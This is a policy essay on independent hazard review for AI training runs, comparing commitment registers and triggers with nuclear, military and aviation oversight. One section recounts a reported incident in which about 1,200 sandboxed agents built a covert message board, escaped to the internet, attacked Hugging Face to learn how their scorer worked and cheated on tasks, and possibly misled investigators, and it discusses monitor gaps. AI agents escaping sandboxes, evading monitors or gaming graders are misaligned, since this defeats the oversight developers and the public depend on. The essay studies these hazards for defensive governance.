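| An agent leaves a message that another agent reads | Staff disconnect the service that carried it |
| A request reaches an outside address that is not on the approved list | All agents pause |
| Three or more of the ten forecasts miss | The developer may not add agents |
| Staff find a connection that the system description omits | Staff close the connection |
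| Another developer reports an escape from a similar sandbox | No checkpoint leaves the sandbox until engineers have compared the designs |

The comparison is imperfect because the Energy Department owns the facilities and can enforce its rule, whereas a voluntary review body would rely on its agreement with the developer. The rule also depends on the contractor recognising the problem. To reduce that dependence, any employee of the invented developer, or any panel member, could report that a trigger had occurred.

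Triggers that are too sensitive would halt runs for trivial reasons, and staff might then avoid recording events. There may also be more real incidents than the public knows about. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but if the figure is even roughly right, a panel would need a quick way to sort minor events from serious ones.

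### How 1,200 isolated agents found one another

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents doing something their developer had not planned for. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard it as the first real example of a loss-of-control scenario that researchers had long worried about.

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. To see the models' full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents could install software through a shared package service. Some agents used the service to exchange messages, found a way through it to the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face's systems.

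METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

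Agents divided up the work, and one assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some ran experiments that would help the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

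Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation, instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. In one case, the model did not make clear that an agent had misleadingly described a malicious code change. The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, particularly since other copies of it had joined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, described the AI-written analysis as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

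Many of the descriptions of individual episodes come from AI summaries that the investigators could not fully verify, so the counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI and METR had also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked, two of the subjects a hazard reviewer would most want to understand. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

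### Which parts could an earlier analysis have listed?

Horatau considers the incident a familiar security failure and simply bad design, because OpenAI isolated the agents but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. One of the investigators took a different view of the agents' behaviour in the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right, because Horatau is describing the system's design and the investigator is describing what the agents did.

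| Part of the incident | Type of hazard | What reviewers could have examined beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to be isolated shared a package service with internet access | Known elsewhere | The network diagram |
| OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in these evaluations | Known elsewhere | A list of which monitors covered which work |
| Persistent agents with impossible tasks had access to the shared service | Combination of known parts | Past results for each task, read alongside the network diagram |
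| Hundreds of agents organised themselves and took risks for the group | New behaviour | Little before May, then the first messages between agents |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI's controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time. A hazard analysis might therefore have listed "agent reaches the internet" and recorded the package service as a safeguard. A reviewer would have had to ask what would happen if that service had a fault. Nobody could have named the previously unknown flaws that the agents used, but analysts could have assumed that some existed.

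The impossible tasks were easier to find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A count of past results would have identified them before the July tests, but it would not have shown which ones were truly impossible or how far agents stuck on them would go.

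By July, the agents' communication was no longer completely new either. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the package service as an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

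The invented triggers would have reopened the review in May if somebody had noticed and reported the first exchange of messages. But a reopened review might not have prevented the attack. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. A panel that examined the same repairs might also have approved the restart.

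A panel might have been more useful for passing on what some employees already knew. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen agents using it. Reviewers who asked every team about unexplained agent behaviour might have learned about the board and recognised its importance. This is speculation, and it is easier to know what to ask in hindsight.

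### OpenAI's replay of the incident

In October, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring to test whether it would have caught them. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. During the actual incident, OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alert that led to the discovery until July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

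OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in. The replay is decent evidence that the new monitors can recognise this particular behaviour, but Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of similar behaviour, so the replay partly tested the monitors on what they had been improved to spot. And an early alert is useful only if people act on it. On 27 June the responders received an alert, correctly identified the message board, and let the evaluation continue.

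A real case in September gives better evidence on both points. During a training run, a model found a route to the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Business Today reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. Nobody had scripted this escape, but the company had been looking for this kind of event since July.

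Diario TI also reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training can wake staff at any hour, and most other alerts wait for office hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The hypothetical developer could arrange a harder test than a replay. Before week one, it would stop adjusting its monitors, and outside specialists would then design an attack its engineers had never seen. The panel would record how long the monitors took to detect the attack and how long the on-call engineer took to stop the agents.

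## How are a developer's commitments tracked until they are met?

A register of commitments is meant to keep a developer's promises from being forgotten. If the on-call engineer took nine minutes to stop the agents in such a test, the panel would record a finding and the developer would probably promise to do better. By week five, the engineer might have changed jobs, and the managers deciding whether to continue the run might never have heard of the promise.

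### Recommendations, tracked commitments and binding conditions

A recommendation is advice that the developer may decline. A tracked commitment is the developer's recorded promise to do or show something by a named gate, with an owner and a test for closing it. A binding condition goes further, because the developer cannot waive it alone. For the slow stop in the invented run, the three might read:

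- **Recommendation:** the developer should consider a faster way to stop the agents.
- **Tracked commitment:** before week one, the head of infrastructure will show that all agents stop within 60 seconds of an alarm.
- **Binding condition:** under its contract, the company that rents out the cluster will not switch it on until the review body has confirmed the drill results.

TVA needs an operating licence to run the Clinch River reactor, so it must resolve the questions that ACRS left for that stage. When Altman pledged "employee-like access", he set no date, named nobody responsible and gave no test for whether the pledge had been met, which partly explains why people still disagree about whether OpenAI has kept it.

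### From wording to closure

A commitment should be worded so that an outsider could tell if the developer had failed to meet it. "Improve the stop procedure" is too vague, because almost any change would count. Each commitment should have one named owner with the authority and budget to do the work, and responsibility should pass to a named successor if that person leaves.

The deadline for a commitment should be a gate, meaning a point in training that the developer can't pass until it has met the commitment, rather than a calendar date, because training schedules move. The gate needs an exact definition, such as "before the scheduler starts the first task of week five". Otherwise a team under pressure could describe week five as an extension of week four.

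The developer and the panel should agree on the evidence and the pass mark when they write the entry. Someone who neither owns the commitment nor reports to its owner then checks the evidence. For the most serious findings, the checker should be on the review body's staff. Another team at the developer could check the rest, with the review body sampling its work. The checker closes the entry and records the date, the test results and the version of the system tested.

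If the developer misses a commitment, work stops at the gate. The developer may ask for an extension, but it should ask before the gate, propose a temporary restriction and leave the original deadline visible in the register.

This is how an invented register might look on the first working day after week four.

| Commitment | Owner | Gate | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents stop within 60 seconds of an alarm | Head of infrastructure | Before week one | 60 timed drills, ten at night and ten with the scheduler crashed, all within the limit | **Closed.** The slowest drill took 48 seconds. A reviewer chose the times and read the logs |
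| The monitor records everything the agents do | Head of monitoring | End of week four | 500 planted test actions, all in the record | **Overdue.** The record contains 488. The run is paused |
| The package server contacts no unapproved address | Head of network security | Before week one | An outside tester with an agent's permissions fails to reach one | **Wrongly closed.** The only evidence is a message: "Fix goes out Friday" |

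Sixty successful drills are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, by the rule of three. The developer could easily run more, since most of the drills need no human response.

A score of 488 out of 500, nearly 98%, may not be enough to close the second entry. If all twelve missing actions came from programs that agents had left running after their sessions ended, the monitor would have a specific gap that an agent could use.

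The third entry is the most dangerous because its false closure let agents work for four weeks beside a route that nobody had tested, whereas the overdue entry stopped the run. The developer would now have to reopen the third entry, test the server, and search four weeks of logs for outside requests before it could trust any checkpoint. It could have prevented the false closure by barring owners from closing their own entries and requiring an attached test result for every closure. Reviewers should also reread a sample of closed entries at every gate.

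### How the US military tracks hazards

MIL-STD-882E already contains much of this procedure. The Department of Defense requires a "closed-loop" system that tracks each hazard from its discovery to the verification of its safeguards and the formal acceptance of any remaining risk. Contractors and the government can both access it.

Each hazard has a fixed initial risk rating as a baseline and a target rating that the programme manager plans to reach. It may also have ratings for particular events, such as a test flight with a certain version of the software. When a contract includes the standard's detailed tracking task, the record must also name the person responsible for action, the method of checking, and everyone who has accepted the risk. A log preserves every change to the record, so a team cannot secretly downgrade a serious hazard.

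The standard requires engineers to verify that a safeguard is in place and, separately, to validate that it works. In the invented run, someone could verify in minutes that the stop command was installed, but validating it required the drills. The standard also doesn't allow a hazard to be called "eliminated" because of training, warnings or protective equipment. A promise to brief the on-call engineers could therefore reduce a risk but not take the hazard off the list.

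Someone with enough authority must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. According to a 2012 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks, but Serious ones go to a more senior executive and High ones to the head of acquisition for the service or agency. A representative of the future users must also agree to accept Serious and High risks. At an AI developer, a similar rule would prevent a research lead with a deadline from accepting the greatest risks of their own run.

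According to the same presentation, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. If the hypothetical developer replaced its package server, the old acceptance would lapse.

Like the Energy Department, the military can enforce its rules on contractors, which a voluntary review body could not do. The standard may also change. In a 2024 presentation, DeLuca describes a working group that was to recommend whether to revise it, replace parts of it, or cancel it in favour of one from outside government.

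### Findings carried forward in UK reactor reviews

In the Generic Design Assessment, British regulators assess a reactor design before any company builds it at a particular site. They separate problems that block full acceptance from those that can wait. *GDA Step 1 of the GE Hitachi SMR*, an official report on the environmental side of the process, explains that a design with unresolved "GDA Issues" can receive only an interim acceptance, and only if the company has credible plans for resolving them.

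Less serious matters become Assessment Findings, which pass to the company that will build and run the plant. In its assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design adapted for Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) listed 95 design modifications from the process and 243 findings for the future operator. An ONR specialist who carried forward six findings on the design explained that they did not undermine it. They mainly concerned evidence that would become available only during detailed design, construction and commissioning.

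ONR's *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024) reports that 255 of about 700 safety and security findings were still open on 11 September 2024, nearly 12 years after the regulators accepted the reactor's generic design in December 2012. Each had a milestone instead of a date, so a finding assigned to "fuel load" must be closed before anyone starts loading fuel into the core. ONR also examined the findings before agreeing to some activities, including the bulk installation of mechanical and electrical equipment in the first unit.

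ONR moved a small number of milestones at the operator's request, because the originals were estimates made before the project began. It judged that the operator had prioritised the more significant findings and was making good progress. Readers can only partly check that judgement, because the published list gives just headlines and milestones. ONR released this update in response to a freedom of information request. An AI review body could publish its register routinely, with sensitive details removed.

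A similar handover can happen within an AI developer. When the invented training run ends, the training team may move to its next project while a product team prepares the agent for customers. Any open commitment about tracing the agent's code would then need a new owner, who should accept it in writing before the previous owner leaves.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX changed after its hazard assessment

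Even a properly closed entry becomes unreliable if engineers later change what they tested. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. Boeing also removed a requirement for high g-force, so a false reading from a single sensor could now activate MCAS, and do so repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian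 Airlines flight in March 2019, which both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake, and had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assessment did not reproduce the accidents' sensor failure, which also set off several other alerts.

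The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the implications of MCAS were hard to recognise because separate groups received information about it in fragments. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the redesign. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

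The redesign was therefore not a secret, but the hazard assessment did not automatically go back to everyone who had relied on it. If a shared register had recorded 0.6 degrees as the assessed limit, the new figure would have given the certification engineers a reason to review the assessment again. They might still have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots.

### The change test in 10 CFR 50.59

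A reactor operator cannot ask the regulator about every change, so a US rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes need approval. The rule is reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator needs a licence amendment to change the plant or its procedures, or to run a test that its safety report does not describe, unless the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change or test meets none of eight criteria. The table groups the criteria into five questions and gives an invented AI change that would meet each one.

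| Would the change... | Invented example |
|---|---|
| make a known accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally more likely? | Engineers add 300 addresses to the package server's approved list |
| make the consequences of either more than minimally worse? | Agents receive passwords to the company's main code store |
| create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result? | Agents may now send one another messages |
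| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | The time limit for stopping the agents rises from 60 to 90 seconds |
| depart from the approved method of analysis? | Staff time the drills from the engineer's click instead of from the alarm |

A change in the method of measurement is easy to overlook. A drill that took 75 seconds could pass the 60-second limit if staff started the clock 20 seconds later, even though the agents would stop no sooner. The nuclear rule does allow a change to part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

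According to NRC (1997), the operator itself decides whether a change needs approval. It must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months. That interval is thirteen times as long as the invented run, so an AI developer should send each evaluation to the review body on the day it makes the change. Reviewers could then examine a sample of the changes the developer had decided not to submit for approval.

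A more serious weakness of self-assessment is that a team may underestimate the effect of its own change. The MCAS redesign would seem to meet the second criterion, but engineers confident that pilots would respond in time might have called the increase minimal. To reduce this risk, somebody outside the invented training team could answer the questions, and an uncertain answer could count as a yes.

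Small changes can also add up. Under the nuclear rule, the baseline for each decision includes the changes the operator has already made. If eight successive changes each raised a risk by 5%, and evaluators called each increase minimal, the total increase would be about 48%. An AI developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the panel reviewed as well as with the previous one.

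### When may a company revise a promise?

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic once made a much larger promise than any in the invented register. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

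Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly on AI safety. Some safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

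Competition was another reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company accepts that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

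The policy now makes narrower promises in an appendix on competitors, which first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They apply to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

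Critics objected to the loss of the pledge and to what it implied about other promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. In a second article, he argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is good. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company.

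Anthropic acknowledges that its old policy applied regardless of what competitors did, and that it already expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. Outsiders therefore relied on the pledge to hold even in that situation. Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company could leave the field to developers with weaker safeguards is serious, and its reasons for the change may be good. But those reasons were largely foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise, and a company that foresees an exception should write it into the promise at the start.

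In November Anthropic showed that it would still accept a delay without the pledge. Besides postponing its next pretraining run, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. These actions are better evidence of the company's intentions than a policy document, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to continue the delay. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold the model back.

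For ordinary safety work, Anthropic now has a public roadmap of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress openly and to try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves a goal's wording, target date and outcome. For example, it lists the goal for internal attack testing as completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

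The roadmap's list of updates shows why someone other than the developer should check closures. In October Anthropic (2026) wrote that it believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first goal of its long-range security research. This may be fair, but with the words "broadly" and "substantive", the claim could still be true if some parts were unfinished. In July Anthropic had also changed the 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution that shapes its models' behaviour. The deadline now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, instead of from the internal update. Anthropic called this a clarification, although it could let the company publish later. The old wording is still there, so readers can judge the change.

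A review body could allow revisions under stricter rules. The invented developer would have good reason to change an entry if it found that its 60-second limit makes agents lose work without making anybody safer, or that a different safeguard protects better. It would propose the new wording before the gate, the panel would comment publicly, and the old promise would stay in force until somebody other than its owner approved the replacement. Running out of time would justify requesting an extension with the run paused, but not a weaker test. Competition would rarely be relevant to such small promises, since a rival's progress does not affect how quickly the developer's agents need to stop.

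### Would developers promise only what is easy to count?

A developer that wants a good record has an incentive to make easy commitments, such as staff briefings, and avoid anything it might fail to do. A more ambitious developer would then look worse. A developer could also close 27 of 30 entries and announce a 90% completion rate, even if the three open ones concerned the sandbox, the monitor and the stop command.

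ONR warns that the number of open findings at Hinkley Point C is not a reliable sign of the design's maturity, and advises against comparing the numbers for different reactors. Findings vary in significance, and some cover work that any new plant would need. A review body should therefore avoid publishing completion rates. It could instead list every serious open commitment, how long it has been open, and which gate it blocks.

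It would also help if developers did not choose the subjects of their commitments. Each entry in the hypothetical register would come from a finding or a hazard in the analysis, and the panel would list serious hazards that had no commitment. If a developer promised 30 briefings but nothing to address "the agent learns to tamper with its tests", the register would still show that hazard without a commitment.

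Some rows in the register are hard to fill because no drill can show that an agent has no inclination to cheat. The developer could commit to partial tests, such as inspecting 500 randomly chosen solutions by hand and trying tasks the agent has never seen, but passing them all would not rule out that inclination. The required evidence for such a row could instead be a written argument that two named reviewers have examined, with any disagreement attached. The register would record their judgement and its date, and the row would stay open for re-examination at every later gate. This is slower and less tidy than counting drills, and the reviewers could be wrong, but it is better than leaving out a hazard because nobody can measure it.

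## Who would staff and pay the body, and what could it stop?

A review body needs permanent staff, so that someone at each review gate remembers why a hazard entry was left open at the previous one. It also needs funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which examines hazards at nuclear weapons sites, has both, and the department it reviews must by law respond to its recommendations. But the board cannot order a site to stop work, and since January 2025 it has had too few members to use its powers normally.

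### Advice that the Energy Department must answer

According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an entry in AllGov's online guide to federal agencies, the Department of Energy and its predecessor ran weapons sites for some 40 years with little outside oversight. In the 1980s, press reports of contamination and safety violations led Congress to investigate and then create the board.

DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests 120 full-time posts, about 80 of them technical. Many of the technical staff have worked on Navy reactors, nuclear weapons or civilian power plants, and the board keeps resident inspectors at five sites. By law, it must review the designs of new facilities as well as the operation of existing ones.

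The board's main power is to send the energy secretary formal recommendations, though as AllGov notes, it cannot enforce them. A secretary who accepts a recommendation must write and carry out a plan, and one who rejects it must report the rejection to committees in Congress, all on the public record. The board can also hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and require the department to report on a safety question.

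In one recent case, the board got a design changed without making a formal recommendation. Its staff had found cast-iron fittings, which tend to perform badly in earthquakes, in new fire-suppression systems at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. They had raised a similar concern at Los Alamos in 2016. In April 2024 the board advised the department to warn all its sites, and the department did so in January 2025. DNFSB staff then looked for other projects whose specifications did not prohibit cast iron. Their questions led officials to discover the fittings in the design of a plutonium plant at Savannah River, and contractors removed them from the design before any were installed.

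This account comes from the board's own request for money, and the case is weak evidence about unfamiliar hazards because engineers already knew how such fittings fail. It is still a clear example of outside reviewers finding a fault while the design was easy to change. A formal recommendation can take much longer. The board made one in 2019 about how Pantex applied the department's nuclear safety rule and closed it in January 2025, after the plant had replaced ceilings from which debris could have fallen onto nuclear explosives. An eight-week training run would end long before such a process did.

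### How the board lost its strongest power

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board should have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. It fell to two in January 2025, below the three it needs for a quorum, according to GAO (2025), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. One of the two left that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). Since 2020, the law has stopped most members from staying on after their terms expire (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

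The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could offer "only nonbinding advice". That year ended in January 2026. In August, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' appeal, said the board still had only one member and could not issue formal recommendations. The agency has kept its staff and most of its funding. According to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026), Congress gave it $42 million of the $45 million requested for fiscal 2026.

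The board has also had trouble getting information, despite its legal right to request documents from the department and its contractors. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access* reports that a dispute settled by an agreement years earlier appears to have returned. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board's chair told Congress in summer 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases. These complaints come from the board and its supporters, and the department may have security reasons for some refusals.

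An AI review body could guard against empty seats by letting members serve until a successor arrives and having more than one authority appoint them. It could also let its permanent reviewers issue ordinary findings without a board vote. Securing access to documents is harder. A right to documents has little value if nobody enforces it, so the agreement with a developer should state what happens after a refusal. In the invented run, for example, week one could not begin until the developer either supplied the network diagram or published its reason for withholding it.

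### Permanent staff, outside experts and their conflicts

The search for cast-iron fittings depended on an organisation that could connect a concern from 2016 with a design not yet built in 2025. Permanent reviewers of AI developers could likewise remember that a developer's package server had failed a test two runs earlier, or that a manager had promised a night drill and then left. A panel hired for one review would have to find this in the files, and might not know to look for it.

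Permanent staff have conflicts of interest too. Reviewers who visit the same developer for years may come to share its assumptions, and some will hope to work there, since the developer can probably pay them more. They may also hesitate to criticise a sandbox they accepted earlier. An outside expert has no earlier verdict to defend and may know about a recently discovered attack. A small body also could not employ a full-time specialist in every subject it might need.

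But the experts' independence is hard to secure because the field is so small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It takes no payment from the companies, but it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their products. It acknowledges that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its reviews of Anthropic contain plenty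 of criticism. The disclosures at least let readers take the connections into account.

Other conflicts are financial. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors who used to work for AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), they also warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. On the hypothetical panel, an expert with shares in the developer might gain from a prompt start, while one with shares in a rival might gain from a delay. Consulting firms can have similar conflicts. NPR reports that Accenture, which agreed in September to place evaluators inside Anthropic, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its AI tools.

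If the body rejected everyone with a connection to the industry, it would have few people left who could find a fault in a grader. It could instead bar shareholdings and current contracts, disclose weaker connections, and avoid panels made up only of a developer's former employees. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. The body could change each developer's lead reviewer every two years to bring in fresh doubts, and keep the register and old test results for the new reviewer to use.

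### What would the body cost?

Under the 20-day timetable, thirty reviews a year would mean two or three under way at any time, so the body would need three panels. Each panel has four permanent reviewers, making 12. If two more people checked submissions for completeness and four followed tracked commitments, the body would have 18 technical staff. Adding one support post for every two technical posts, as at the DNFSB, would bring the total to roughly 27.

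The DNFSB's budget request comes to $375,000 per post, including rent, computing and travel. At that rate, 27 staff would cost about $10.1 million a year. The two outside experts on each panel would each spend about six days on a review, or 360 days a year between all the panels. At an assumed $2,000 a day, they would add about $0.7 million. Specialists in reinforcement learning may cost far more than the DNFSB's staff, whose salaries and benefits average about $263,000. If the AI body had to pay its staff twice that, its total budget would be about $18 million a year.

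The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Department of Commerce that evaluates models companies submit voluntarily before release, has a budget of similar size. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts it at $15 million and considers this too little for systematic testing. His figure comes from a May 2026 report by Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis for IFP, another think tank. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which the America First Policy Institute has also proposed and which was in the original draft of the Great American AI Act. CAISI's work is broader than hazard review, so these figures do not show what a review body would need, but they suggest that $18 million is not extravagant.

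### Contract, levy, pooled fund or public budget

A contract between developer and reviewer is the quickest way to fund reviews, since it needs no new law and the company whose project creates the work pays for it. But a reviewer who needs the next contract may be lenient with the client. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. California's SB 813, a new law on AI auditors, allows them to accept market-rate payment from the company they assess but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but a disappointed developer can still hire another reviewer the next year.

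A developer can pressure reviewers even if it doesn't pay them, because it controls their time and access. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, then gave it four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Changing who funds the reviewers would therefore do little unless the agreement also guaranteed their time.

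With a levy, every large developer would pay a share of the body's costs, even if it disliked the body's findings. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms. Thomas (2026), writing in Lawfare, proposed a federally supervised equivalent for AI in April. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body with industry funding and a board of independent technical experts (Claims Journal, 2026). A levy needs legal authority to prevent companies from withdrawing at will. Fortune (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate functions to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Companies that fund the body may still expect to help write the rules, and a flat charge would be hardest on the smallest developer.

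Koivula and Tlaie prefer a pooled fund, to which leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this share was $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025, so two contributions at the low end could pay for even the $18 million body. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. This would break the commercial tie between a developer and its reviewer without waiting for legislation. But because contributions would be voluntary, a company could stop paying after a damaging finding. Companies would therefore need to commit several years ahead, and the body would be wise to hold a year's costs in reserve.

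Public money removes the developers' financial influence but gives politicians influence instead. Congress can underfund a body, as many people think it has done with CAISI, or a president can leave its seats empty. Philanthropy has so far covered part of the gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support the whole field. A legally required levy looks like the most dependable source of money for a standing body, provided someone other than the developers sets the amount. A pooled fund could support the body until such a law exists.

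### Four degrees of power

Suppose that on day 12 of a review the panel finds that the package server forwards requests to outside addresses. The hypothetical developer plans to begin training on day 21 and thinks the risk is small. The body's powers determine what happens next.

If the body can only advise in private, it can write to the developer's head of infrastructure but cannot make her act. Engineers may speak more frankly to a reviewer who will not publish, and attackers and competitors learn nothing from the letter. But no outsider will know if the developer ignores the advice, though a court could still order the company to produce the letter.

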